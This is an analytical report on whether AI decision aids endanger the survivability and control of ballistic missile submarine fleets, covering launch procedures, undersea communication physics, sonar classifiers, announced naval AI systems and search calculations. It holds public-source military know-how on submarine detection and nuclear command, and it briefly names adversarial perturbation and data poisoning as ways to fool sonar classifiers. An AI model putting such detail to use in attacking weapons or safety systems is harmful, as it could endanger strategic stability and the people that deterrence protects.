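# Whether AI decision aids threaten the survivability and control of sea-based nuclear deterrents

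## How a sea-based deterrent works and where AI could enter it

A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and hides at sea. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India operate them, and Pakistan and North Korea are trying to put nuclear weapons on simpler diesel-electric submarines. The Soviet Union was the first to fit a submarine with ballistic missiles, in 1955. Such missiles arguably mattered little to strategy until 1959, when the US Navy combined them with nuclear propulsion, as the retired British admiral John Gower recounts in a chapter of Medcalf, Mansted and colleagues' *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent* (2020). A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear-powered submarine can stay submerged for about as long as its food lasts.

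States pay for ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) so that they can carry out a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation after absorbing an enemy's first strike. Missile silos and bomber bases are fixed, so an attacker with enough accurate warheads might hope to destroy them all at once, but it would have to find a submarine before it could aim at it. An attacker who expects some submarines to survive and fire back has little to gain from striking first. Britain relies on submarines alone. China has long depended on land-based missiles, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that it is building more Type 094 SSBNs and a new class, the Type 096. The report puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads.

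Software could change how these boats hide, how navies hunt them and how governments command them. Most of this software consists of decision aids, which are programs that sort data, estimate a situation or recommend an action but leave the decision to a person. Many newer aids use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A sea-based deterrent can fail if its boats don't survive or if its government loses control of them, so whether such aids endanger it is two separate questions.

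Survivability is the likelihood that enough submarines outlast an attack to retaliate. Control is the assurance that crews use the weapons on a proper order and never otherwise. A deterrent needs both. Tom Stefanick, a Brookings Institution fellow, writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that a substantial number of submarines must keep operating and must be able to receive orders at any time in a crisis or a war. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1988) warned that although Soviet missiles could not hit American submarines at sea, they could hit some of the communications facilities the submarines depended on for orders.

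*Who Will Command China's New SSBN Fleet* (The Diplomat, 2017) distinguishes between positive and negative control. Positive control means the force can always launch when leaders want it to, while negative control means it never launches when they don't. These goals conflict. For example, a lock that stops a disobedient crew from launching will also stop an obedient one if the code to open it fails to arrive.

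### Open ocean and bastion

American SSBNs patrol the Atlantic and Pacific largely alone. They are extremely quiet and, according to Stefanick, have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of water. They rely on making the enemy's first step, the search, hopeless, which also spares the rest of the US fleet from escort duty.

Russia and China instead keep their boats mainly in bastions, which are defended sea areas near home. They do this because their boats have been easier to detect and sail from ports close to the territory of American allies, where surveillance can begin as soon as they leave. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas, the Sea of Okhotsk and waters off Kamchatka. Analysts place the Chinese boats in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. An adversary knows roughly where to look for them but has to get past mines, fixed sensors, aircraft, surface ships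 and attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines and carry no long-range nuclear missiles.

This arrangement complicates anti-submarine warfare, which involves finding, tracking and, in war, destroying submarines. It is called strategic when the targets are SSBNs and tactical when they are other submarines, but in a bastion both kinds of submarine operate in the same waters. A navy hunting Chinese attack submarines for ordinary wartime reasons may therefore find an SSBN without intending to threaten China's deterrent, and Beijing could not easily tell that this was unintended.

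How long China will keep its missile submarines in its bastion depends partly on missile range. RUSI's *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age* describes China's six Type 094 submarines as relatively noisy and unable to slip reliably through the straits into the open Pacific. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a test missile more than 7,000 kilometres into the South Pacific. Weitz (2026), in *China's Nuclear Coming of Age*, took the launch as the first signal that China might strike the continental United States from protected home waters. Defence24's *China's sea-based component and the gaps in Washington's response* disputes this for the South China Sea, which is roughly 11,000 kilometres from Seattle. It argues that a submarine would have to move north, perhaps to the Bohai Sea, to threaten even the north-western states. The test alone cannot settle the disagreement,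 because the missile flew well short of 11,000 kilometres.

Britain and France patrol the open ocean like the Americans, but with four boats each, and both aim to keep at least one at sea at all times. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2025) dates the British patrols from April 1969, and the Ministry of Defence pledges in its *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update* (2025) to continue them "24 hours a day, 365 days a year". According to Gower, continuous patrols prevent an enemy from wiping out the force in port. They also mean that a government in a crisis need not visibly send a submarine to sea, which might look like preparation for war. Naval News' *China's Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* quotes an analyst who thinks China is also moving toward continuous patrols.

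On an ordinary day, so small a force may have only one boat that is certain to survive a surprise attack, so that boat's departure and return matter a great deal. In the survey by Medcalf and colleagues, Corentin Brustlein explains that a French SSBN is most exposed near its base, where it has to pass the narrows off Brest, and that the navy can assign up to four frigates and two attack submarines to protect it.

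### From the leader to the boat

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn leaders, support their decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives one estimate of about 250 separate systems in the American NC3. Many of them also serve ordinary military operations.

Nuclear-armed states differ in who may order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the President alone decides, and advisers may offer advice but must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). In Britain the Prime Minister decides, and in France the President. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia as also having a single decision-maker, while India and Pakistan give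 the authority to collective bodies headed by their prime ministers. In China, the Central Military Commission, the top of the military hierarchy, decides.

China has also leaned hard towards negative control. It has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* finds that, when forced to choose, its leaders put strict control ahead of the missile force's survivability. Separate storage does not suit a submarine on patrol, because its missiles are useless without their warheads. In *Tides of Change*, Zhao foresees a difficult choice between tight central command and some autonomy for crews, perhaps including authority to launch under conditions set in advance.

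The British launch procedure is unusually well documented, and *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes it from start to finish as far as public information allows. The Prime Minister hears the options and chooses one. The armed forces advise on feasibility but have no formal say. Staff then draft a firing message that identifies the target package and the time of launch. The Prime Minister authenticates it at a secure site, usually a bunker deep under the Ministry of Defence, and from then on two authenticated operators handle the message together at every stage. Transmitters send it by several routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack on the country. Aboard the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode the message using code material that matches the sets at the Prime Minister's end. The submarine moves to a launch position and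 fires at the stated time. After launch, nobody can recall or destroy the missile. In peacetime, the missiles have no targets loaded and the submarine is at several days' notice to fire.

The weak link is the last stretch, through the water. Seawater conducts electricity, and a conductor absorbs radio waves. The distance over which a signal falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its strength is the skin depth:

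δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

Here f is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability and σ the conductivity, which Dea, Radosevic and colleagues (2017), in *Land and Undersea Field Testing of Very Low Frequency RF Antennas*, take as 4 mhos per metre for the sea. The skin depth is then about 2.5 centimetres at 100 megahertz, in the FM broadcasting band, and about 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz, in the very low frequency (VLF) band. Ten metres down, a 20-kilohertz signal has roughly 0.4% of the strength it had just under the surface, and twenty metres down it has about a hundred-thousandth. The formula works reasonably well in practice. When the same engineers lowered a receiver to the sea floor, signals from a US Navy transmitter weakened by 28 decibels, against a calculated 31.

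Very low frequency (VLF) radio can reach a submerged submarine because the shore stations use antennas hundreds of metres in size and up to megawatts of power. It is the main channel for launch orders to American boats, according to The War Zone's *This Buoy Helps Ballistic Missile Submarines Get Nuclear Strike Orders*. But VLF penetrates only a few tens of metres of seawater, as Ofcom's *Vigil finale* (2021) explains, and it carries data too slowly for speech. A deeper boat has to float an antenna buoy up towards the surface. Even lower frequencies penetrate further but carry data more slowly.

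A submarine cannot carry a transmitter of that size, and any signal it did send could give away its position, so the crew listens without answering. Writing for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s, John Weinstein, a US command-and-control official, defended the American rule that boats do not even acknowledge a launch order before firing. British sailors get one very short message a week from their families and cannot reply. A government therefore never gets confirmation that a message has arrived. Its confidence that messages get through comes from drills with dummy firing messages and from independent analysis of each patrol's radio record. Gower concludes that a leader in doubt should hold the order back until the last safe moment, because a cancellation might not arrive in time.

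American crews also check launch orders themselves, as the retired US Navy captain Mel Lyman described in *Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League article written out of irritation with the film. The order, or emergency action message, contains a code that must exactly match a sealed code the crew keeps under two-person control. Since October 1997 the captain's firing key has also been kept in a safe. Nobody on board knows the combination, so the crew must derive it from a value in the message. American submarines previously had no such lock because a launch already needed so many people's cooperation that a lock was thought to add nothing. Lyman denies that fear of a rogue crew prompted the change, and says a second independent code gives the captain more confidence that the order is real.

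British boats have no such locks because Britain's government might no longer exist when a captain has to decide whether to fire. Each Prime Minister writes a letter to the submarine captains, which is kept in a safe inside another safe. Forces News lists four instructions the letter might contain: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the boat under American or Australian command. A captain may open it only after a long series of checks indicates that the state has been destroyed. The captain could not carry out an order to retaliate if the boat needed help from ashore to fire, so negative control at sea depends on procedure and people.

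Gower and the former submarine commander Robert Forsyth disagree sharply about how far those people should think for themselves. In a reply to Gower, Forsyth wrote that he and a fellow officer on a missile boat had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. He argued that the law obliges a captain to judge an order as well as authenticate it, and he sees that judgement as a last safeguard against a terrible mistake. Gower called the private agreement a clear breach of orders and sees the captain's judgement as a weakness in the deterrent.

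### Sonar, errors and software

Radio fades within metres in water, but sound travels a long way, so submarine hunters rely mostly on sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise a vessel makes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but the pulse reveals the hunter's presence to anyone in the area. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French SSBN collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

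Any detector can miss a submarine that is there or raise a false alarm by reporting one that isn't. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, and for a given signal quality, no setting avoids this tradeoff. Stefanick explains that searching a large, noisy ocean involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a submarine is present. If there were a million an hour and only one in ten thousand produced a false alarm, operators would still face a hundred every hour. Longer listening and larger hydrophone arrays improve the tradeoff, but only up to the point where the ocean's own fluctuations blur the sound.

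A classifier is a trained model that assigns a signal to a category, such as tanker, tug or submarine. It learns from labelled recordings and can err on sounds unlike them. An enemy might also cause errors through adversarial perturbation (a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err) or data poisoning (corrupting the training data). A large language model is a generative system trained on text that can summarise, answer questions, plan and advise. It can summarise many reports in clear prose, but the summary may read just as well when it is wrong.

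With every decision aid, a person still decides whether to act, but that person may not check the software well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what the machine misses, without enough checking. A nuclear crisis involves time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, and the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that these conditions make automation bias worse.

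### Four points of entry

The most obvious place for AI is in the search for an adversary's submarines. A classifier can sift sonar recordings for a faint submarine, other software can combine sonar with satellite and radar data, and a planning program can recommend where to send the next patrol aircraft. If these aids let a navy find more submarines without overwhelming its operators with false alarms, fewer submarines will survive an attack. Whether any system now in service comes close to this is a separate question.

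AI can also help the submarine avoid detection, through its own sensors and planning. The same kind of classifier can warn a captain that a quiet attack submarine is closing in, and a planning aid can propose a route, speed and depth that make detection less likely. These aids affect control as well as survivability, because a boat that goes deep to hide loses radio contact unless it trails an antenna. If a false alarm leads the captain to dive deep, the boat may lose its link to the government. On a British boat, AI could affect control more directly if software ever helped the captain judge whether the state had ceased to exist.

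AI could route orders through a damaged communications network and keep messages moving while an enemy jams or attacks it. Saltini and colleagues regard this as work that people cannot do at machine speed. It bears on both positive control, which fails when an order is lost, and negative control, which fails when a forged order is accepted. But routing is separate from authentication. Checking that a code matches bit for bit requires no estimation, and a model that chooses a message's path need not help decide whether the message is genuine. Proposals to use AI in transmitting orders differ considerably in how close they come to giving it a role in authentication.

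Using AI to advise leaders can also affect control, and it is the hardest of these uses to restrict. Aids can merge warning data, estimate what an enemy is doing and set out options. Some of the influence may be indirect. Shanahan worries that language models used in ordinary intelligence and staff work, far from any nuclear system, could contribute to an assessment that reaches a leader without the leader or their advisers knowing that a machine helped produce it. The sealed codes, the paired operators and the key in the safe establish that an order came from the person entitled to give it, so they offer no protection against an authentic order from a leader misled by bad advice.

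## What navies have fielded or announced

Navies and their suppliers publish far more about hunting submarines than about hiding or commanding them. Their announcements cover systems at different stages. A system is in service if crews use it in ordinary operations, tested if it has run in a trial or exercise, funded if a government has set aside money for it, and proposed if it exists only as a plan or an argument. Most of the AI in the public record has been tested or funded. Officials and engineers describe trials and contracts but rarely confirm that a crew relies on the software every day.

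### Helicopters and patrol aircraft

Aircraft hunt submarines by dropping sonobuoys, which are floats with an underwater microphone and a radio. In July 2026, at the multinational RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii, two US Navy MH-60R helicopters tried out SensorMAX, a program that does part of the work of interpreting the sound the buoys pick up. Its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), says it monitors the frequencies in the incoming sound and helps the crew identify targets. With it, a crew can follow up to eight buoys at once, twice as many as with older equipment.

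SensorMAX is more unusual in how quickly its operators can retrain it. When the buoys pick up a new target, operators on the ground label its sound, retrain the model in under five minutes and send a small update to the helicopter in flight. Retraining makes up for a classifier's weakness on unfamiliar sounds, but the operators still have to know what the new sound is. If they label a trawler as a submarine, the error will reach the helicopter within minutes.

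In *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Fabey reports Lockheed Martin engineer Richard Whitfield's statement that the program cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection phase in a first submarine-detection experiment, which used a standard training target. The company had expected to save about five minutes. The experiment came before RIMPAC, and Fabey gives no figure for the exercise itself.

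Whitfield didn't say how long crews usually take, so a saving of seven and a half minutes could be dramatic if the usual time is ten minutes or modest if it is an hour. Lockheed Martin's announcement also includes no false alarm rate, which makes the saving hard to interpret because a more sensitive setting alone might have produced it.

Whitfield considers SensorMAX ready for real operations. The Navy isn't discussing its plans, and *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) takes nearly all its details of the trial from a press release by SensorMAX's maker. The Navy has tested the system, but the claim that it beats traditional methods comes from the maker.

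Australia, Britain and the United States have a similar project under AUKUS, their defence pact. All three fly the P-8A Poseidon, a long-range patrol aircraft. Breaking Defense (2024) counted 120 American, 12 Australian and nine British P-8As. The AUKUS algorithms let one country's crew process data from another's sonobuoys. Even close allies guard such data, because it reveals where a country has put its buoys, what they can detect and which submarines it is following.

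The project has moved more slowly than its early publicity suggested. The three governments said they had demonstrated the algorithms and would deploy them on the P-8A, according to a statement in MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security*. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. In May 2024 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the P-8 work would be the first of several AUKUS technology projects to reach the field.

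An Australian P-8A first flew with the software in 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre. In June 2026 an MP asked the British government whether the Royal Air Force's P-8s had AI yet. Pollard (2026), a defence minister, replied in *Boeing P-8* that Britain planned to fly the algorithms "in the future" and was learning from its partners' "deployment" of them. "Deployment" could mean routine use on American or Australian aircraft or more trial flights, so the algorithms are best counted as tested.

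The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the crew does. In it, Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who led the work on responsible AI, describes the software as "a helper, not a decider". It combines data feeds and offers the operators quick assessments, and they remain in control. A few months earlier, the partners ran new versions of the algorithms against each other in a US Navy exercise called Black Widow, but the department does not report the scores.

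In its general account of AUKUS, the Australian Department of Defence claims that the algorithms find submarines more quickly than human operators could alone, but it gives no figure. The comparison isn't very informative, because P-8 operators already have software. It would be more useful to know how much faster the same crew becomes when it adds the new algorithms to its existing equipment.

### Britain's Atlantic Net

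Atlantic Net, the first phase of the Royal Navy's larger Atlantic Bastion programme, is meant to keep watch continuously, whereas helicopters and patrol aircraft can stay over a patch of sea for only a few hours. Despite its name, Atlantic Bastion does not confine British SSBNs to a bastion of the Russian kind. Janes places Atlantic Net in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Russian submarines from the Arctic cross to reach the Atlantic. Underwater sensors and uncrewed vessels will collect the data. *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) says AI will analyse the data to detect and track submarines that may be hostile.

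In its tender notice *ATLANTIC NET* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence asked for a first network that a contractor would own and operate as a service under naval oversight. Information would pass through the contractor's software before reaching a naval commander ashore "to inform decision making". A commander who sees only the contacts the software selects cannot notice the ones it missed.

Atlantic Net is funded but not yet in service, and the funding is less definite than the headlines suggested. On 10 November 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence announced a framework agreement with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity Solutions and said the agreement "will pave the way for" £90 million of investment (*£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables*, 2026). In *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*, Allison (2026) quotes the head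 of the Royal Navy promising a working system "within months", while the responsible minister said it would start in 2027.

The minister also said that Atlantic Net would go from concept to service in two years, about half the usual time. But it has already slipped. The tender notice gave 17 December 2025 as the expected deadline for a decision, and the ministry announced the agreement almost eleven months after that date. Proposed later phases would add navy-owned drone vessels, including a large underwater vehicle that could carry weapons.

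The ministry has not said publicly how well the network has to work. It exempted the purchase from the normal procurement law on national security grounds and restricted the technical criteria to bidders. The public notice lists the contract's estimated value as £1.

The ministry says Atlantic Net is partly meant to protect the nuclear deterrent. The network could help by finding a Russian attack submarine before it starts following a British SSBN. It probably threatens Russia's SSBNs less, since most of them stay in bastions well away from the gap, although Russia has to rely on Britain's statements about where the drones will go.

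### Seabed sensors and underwater drones

China has a more ambitious plan, at least on paper. Two American scholars described it in early 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026), now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a five-layer network called the Transparent Ocean. Cables connect sensors and listening arrays on the seabed, and buoys relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound. Ships, aircraft and satellites watch from above. The last layer is AI software that would merge all these data in real time, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain".

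Horowitz judges that the system, from sensors to algorithms, is still in research and prototyping. One sign of this, Horowitz says, is that the known work comes from Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Horowitz also considers a transparent ocean unlikely because communication under water is so difficult. A seabed sensor that detects a submarine is of little use until its data reach someone who can act on them.

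The evidence for all this is thin, and Horowitz acknowledges that the conclusions are tentative. The testimony's footnotes on the network's design and progress cite articles in Defense One and Asia Times. Horowitz gives no detection rate for the Deep Blue Brain and doesn't explain what its operators would do.

In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) of the US Naval War College reports that China is installing an "Underwater Great Wall" of seabed sensors and compares it to SOSUS, the American listening network of the Cold War. Since 2017, Chinese shipyards have also launched seven Dongjian-class surveillance ships to detect submarines by sound, and the navy has probably commissioned all of them. Erickson describes the networks that would link the ships to other sensors as still under development.

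The effect on a nuclear deterrent depends on where the sensors are. Erickson finds that China is building layered detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Farther out, China has fewer sensors and patrol aircraft, and its naval experts believe they know the ocean environment much less well than the Americans do. American SSBNs can hide in the rest of the Pacific. The most exposed submarines are the attack submarines the United States would send towards Taiwan or into the South China Sea. Some of those might be looking for Chinese SSBNs, so the same sensors could make China's deterrent more survivable.

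Underwater drones could carry sensors farther out. Horowitz describes two Chinese designs about 40 metres long, compared with 26 metres for the largest American one, the Orca. China was testing both in the South China Sea in late 2025, and Horowitz lists a range of 18,500 kilometres. Horowitz argues that China leads the world in this field if the drones can do what it suggests.

Erickson reports that Chinese naval experts generally assume their autonomous vehicles lag behind American ones. Those experts may be judging software quality more than hull size, or they may want a bigger budget. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, who says there is "no real way to know" whether the vehicles China has displayed are operational or a form of misdirection.

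American companies are testing pieces of a similar network. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) describes a US Navy exercise, LANTERNFISH 2026, in which seabed sensors detected underwater drones by listening and a sonobuoy then located them by sending out sound. Because the targets were drones, the trial is weak evidence about finding an SSBN. Strachan also imagines a complete hunt in which gliders measure the water, a large drone tows a listening array, seabed sensors classify a contact, and a patrol aircraft combines the reports before attacking. Companies already sell or have tested many of the parts, but the complete hunt is only a proposal.

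### Aboard ships and submarines

Some surface ships are due to get AI of their own. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reported in October that five American destroyers would receive AI for detecting vessels, so that system is announced but not yet in service. AI could also help with a ship's routine work, and the retired naval officer John Babick has set out what the second-in-command of a destroyer should want from it. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, proposes four main uses:

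- searching maintenance records for patterns that come before a breakdown
- condensing logs and reports
- finding the right page of an approved manual during a fire or flood
- helping sailors train between drills

A person makes the decision in each case. Babick's main demand is that the software run entirely on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail in ordinary use, an enemy will try to jam them in war, and a ship that transmits can reveal its position. Babick has a professional interest in this demand, as an EdgeRunner employee with experience running AI on local hardware at sea, but the argument holds up regardless.

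When the link to shore is down, nobody there can check an answer or correct a model. Babick therefore wants the software to show the records behind each recommendation and its confidence level. A maintenance model trained on data from peacetime cruising, for example, might give bad advice when the crew runs the engines much harder in combat. Babick also wants any failure to be obvious, so that sailors notice it before acting on bad output.

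Babick also worries about crews that come to depend on software. Satellite navigation eroded sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation, and the US Navy is still trying to restore it. If a watch relied on AI to match contacts from different sensors and lost the software in battle, it would be worse off than if it had never had the software. Babick wants officers to ask, before they install any tool, what the manual alternative is and whether the crew can still carry it out.

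SSBNs keep radio silence on patrol, so SensorMAX's quick retraining would not work on them. The crew would have to break that silence to send a recording ashore, and then receive the update over a very slow radio channel. A sonar classifier on an SSBN would be limited to its training from before sailing, unless the crew could label new sounds and retrain it on board. Route-planning software would have a similar problem as its information about the ocean and enemy forces became outdated.

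The most specific proposal for a language model on nuclear-powered vessels is to help sailors search engineering manuals, which they now have to search for exact words. An article from CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, suggests a model with about ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to run without a data centre. When a sailor asked a question, the program would find passages with a related meaning in the reactor and steam plant manuals, and the model would write an answer from them.

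Giving a model the right passage makes it less likely to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. But the search can return the wrong passage and the model can misread the right one, so the article goes too far in arguing that this method would remove the danger. Babick also wants answers drawn only from approved manuals, and warns that a tool that blends several sources or falls back on its training data could produce plausible but wrong instructions in an emergency.

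This proposal could extend to SSBNs, but it concerns engineering, not weapons or launch orders. The hunting systems that navies have tested or funded run on aircraft or serve a commander ashore, and none puts a language model on an SSBN.

### How far to trust the public record

Companies describe their products in order to sell them, and navies announce programmes partly to impress rivals and legislatures. Statements that don't serve the speaker's interests are therefore more believable. Pollard's admission that British aircraft were still waiting for the AUKUS algorithms is more informative than the enthusiastic accounts of the trials. Horowitz wanted Congress to take the Chinese threat seriously, so the concession that the Transparent Ocean is still at the prototype stage carries some weight.

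Exercises also make a detector look more accurate than it would be in a real search. The organisers have usually put a submarine in the area, and the crews know it, so a good share of the alarms will be correct. In a real search of the open ocean, almost every sound comes from something other than a submarine, so the same software at the same setting could produce mostly false alarms. A crew that did well at RIMPAC has shown that it can find a submarine placed in its search area, but SSBN crews try to stay away from anyone searching for them.

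A navy's silence about AI on its missile submarines (SSBNs) is little evidence of whether it has any. A navy with excellent AI aboard would want to hide it so that enemies couldn't study its weaknesses or work out how to deceive it, and a navy with none would have little reason to admit that.

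## What physics and search calculations say about finding submarines

Navies cannot hide how sound travels through water or how long it takes to search an ocean, so researchers can use public figures to calculate limits on what any detection software could do. They cannot calculate the range at which a particular sonar would detect a particular submarine, because that depends on classified numbers.

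### The passive sonar equation

A passive sonar detects a submarine when enough of the boat's sound survives the journey to stand out from the background. Engineers work this out in decibels, a scale on which 10 more means ten times the power and 6 more means about four times. *Climate Change and Military Power*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives the condition for a detection as:

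SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

| Term | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | How much sound the submarine radiates | Its design, upkeep and speed |
| TL, transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on the way | Distance, depth, and the water's temperature and salinity |
| NL, noise level | The background sound at the receiver | Shipping, weather, marine life and the listener's own machinery |
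| AG, array gain | How much noise the receiver rejects by listening in one direction | The number and layout of hydrophones (underwater microphones), and the software that combines them |
| PG, processing gain | How much further analysis lifts the signal above the noise | Software and listening time |
| DT, detection threshold | The signal-to-noise ratio needed to report a submarine | How many misses and false alarms operators will accept, and how well software separates submarines from similar sounds |

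The submarine's builders and crew determine its source level, and the ocean determines the transmission loss and most of the noise. Software can improve only the array gain, the processing gain and the detection threshold. Machine learning might pick out a faint machinery tone that simpler programs miss, or reject enough false alarms from whales and trawlers that operators can use a more sensitive setting. How well classifiers do this has to be tested on real recordings.

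For any given recording and false alarm rate, there is a maximum possible chance of detecting a signal in random noise, and no algorithm can beat it. A sonar already close to that limit needs more hydrophones or more listening time to improve much. *Climate Change and Military Power* goes further, arguing that there is almost no useful room left for improvement in picking out modern submarines at long range. That is hard to verify, since nobody outside the navies knows how close their sonars are to the limit. Small gains can also matter a lot because, as the same article notes, a few decibels can raise the chance of detection from 50% to 90%.

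So far, quieter submarines have more than offset better sonar, and Stefanick finds that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines. Open estimates, which may be inaccurate, put the noise of Soviet nuclear-powered submarines of the 1970s at 150 to 170 decibels. They put recent Russian ones at about 110, Chinese ones at 110 to 120 and American ones at about 95.

### How many sensors an ocean needs

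To turn decibels into a distance, the simplest model is spherical spreading, in which sound thins out equally in all directions:

TL = 20 log₁₀ r

Here r is the distance in metres. For example, a sonar that can still detect its target after 80 decibels of loss has a range of 10 kilometres. An improvement of 6 decibels, from software or anything else, doubles the range to 20 kilometres and quadruples the area the sonar covers. Covering 10 million square kilometres, about the area of Canada, then takes about 8,000 sensors instead of 32,000. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so complete coverage would take about a fifth more sensors in each case.

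The 6-decibel improvement cuts the number of sensors needed from 32,000 to 8,000, but that is still a huge number to build, power, connect and repair in deep water, and American SSBNs can hide in an area several times larger than the one these sensors would cover. The target's noise matters even more. If these figures describe a Russian boat at 110 decibels, an American one at 95 can be heard only within 1.8 kilometres, and covering the same area would take about a million sensors, or 250,000 with the improvement.

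In real oceans, sound can fade more slowly or more quickly with distance than spherical spreading predicts. Where a layer of water traps sound, it spreads mostly sideways, and a 6-decibel improvement in sonar could quadruple the detection range. Elsewhere, temperature differences bend sound downward and leave shadow zones that even a better sonar can barely reach. In deep water, sound can curve down and return to the surface tens of kilometres away, so a sonar might detect a submarine at 70 kilometres but miss it at 40.

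Active sonar can reach farther than passive sonar against a very quiet boat, because the hunter controls how loud the pulse is. But the sound has to travel out and back, so under spherical spreading an extra 6 decibels adds only about 40% to the range. The submarine also hears the pulse before the hunter hears the echo.

### Searching, trailing and tracking

A navy could send out moving searchers instead of covering the ocean with sensors. If the target stayed still, a searcher could work through the area in parallel strips, like someone mowing a lawn, and find it within one full sweep. But a moving submarine can slip into a strip the hunter has already searched. In the standard random-search model, the chance of having found it by time t is:

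P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Stefanick points out that a 95% chance of finding the submarine takes about three times as long as one full sweep of the search area, and a 99% chance takes more than four times as long. Even these times are optimistic for the searcher, because they are based on a perfect sensor, no false alarms and a submarine that does not try to evade.

Suppose a hunter moves at 10 knots and can hear any submarine within 10 kilometres. It sweeps 370 square kilometres an hour, so it would need about three years to cover 10 million square kilometres. The US Navy had fifty attack submarines in 2022. Fifty hunters would need about three weeks for one sweep and more than two months to reach a 95% chance of finding a given SSBN. A bastion of a million square kilometres is much easier to search. Ten hunters could sweep it in 11 days and reach a 95% chance in about a month, if the defenders did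 not interfere.

Finding a submarine once is of little use to an attacker who might not strike until next week. The attacker has to maintain a track, a running estimate of the boat's position that software builds from successive detections. Between detections, the area where the boat could be keeps growing. At 5 knots, a submarine last located six hours ago could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres. If each new look produces one false alarm per 10,000 square kilometres, it will produce about one false contact in that circle, and the software could follow that contact instead of the boat.

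Wrong guesses create false tracks that look just like real ones. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms pass a certain density, which differs from system to system, a tracking algorithm can fail even with unlimited computing power. A classifier that removed false alarms or more frequent looks could keep a system below that threshold, but a more sophisticated tracking program working from the same contacts could not make up for the false alarms.

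An attacker can avoid the search altogether by following a boat from the moment it leaves port. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines. In an interview that Stefanick quotes, David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy knew "exactly where they were" and had attack submarines following the Soviet boats at sea. If that recollection is right, hiding in the sea did not by itself make those boats survivable, and the Navy did not need modern AI to follow them, because its submarines were much quieter and could move faster than their targets without giving themselves away.

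Stefanick considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Passive sonar gives a follower the target's direction but no reliable distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out the target's position while keeping up and staying quiet. Underwater drones usually lack the endurance for this. Several drones could combine their bearings, but the communication this requires could reveal them. In theory, a tag fixed to the hull would make the chase unnecessary, but a signal strong enough for hunters to detect would also alert the submarine's own navy.

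### Destroying every boat at once

A disarming strike has to succeed against every boat. The attacker must detect each one, identify it as an SSBN and not an attack submarine or a decoy, track it continuously until the attack, and destroy it. It must do all this at nearly the same time, because any surviving boat may receive an order to fire.

Suppose eight boats are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing all four steps against each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so at least one boat will probably survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 98.7% chance against each boat. If the four steps were equally hard, the attacker would have to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

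The outcomes might not be independent, though. All eight boats might share a noisy pump or patrol habits that an enemy has worked out, so whatever exposed one would expose the rest. If the chance of destroying each boat stayed at 90%, perfect correlation would raise the chance of destroying all eight from 43% to 90%. AI could strengthen the correlation, because an attacker would probably use the same classifier against every boat. If it recognised one boat of a class, it would probably recognise the others, and a flaw in it could make it miss them all.

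Outcomes can also depend on each other in ways that help the defender. The first explosion might warn the other crews, or the attacker might have one hunter too few and so nearly always miss a boat. At the extreme, the attacker's chance of complete success could fall to 20% even if its chance against each boat stayed at 90%.

This multiplication doesn't help Britain or France when either has only one boat at sea, because the attacker's chance of destroying the force at sea is then the same as its chance of destroying that boat.

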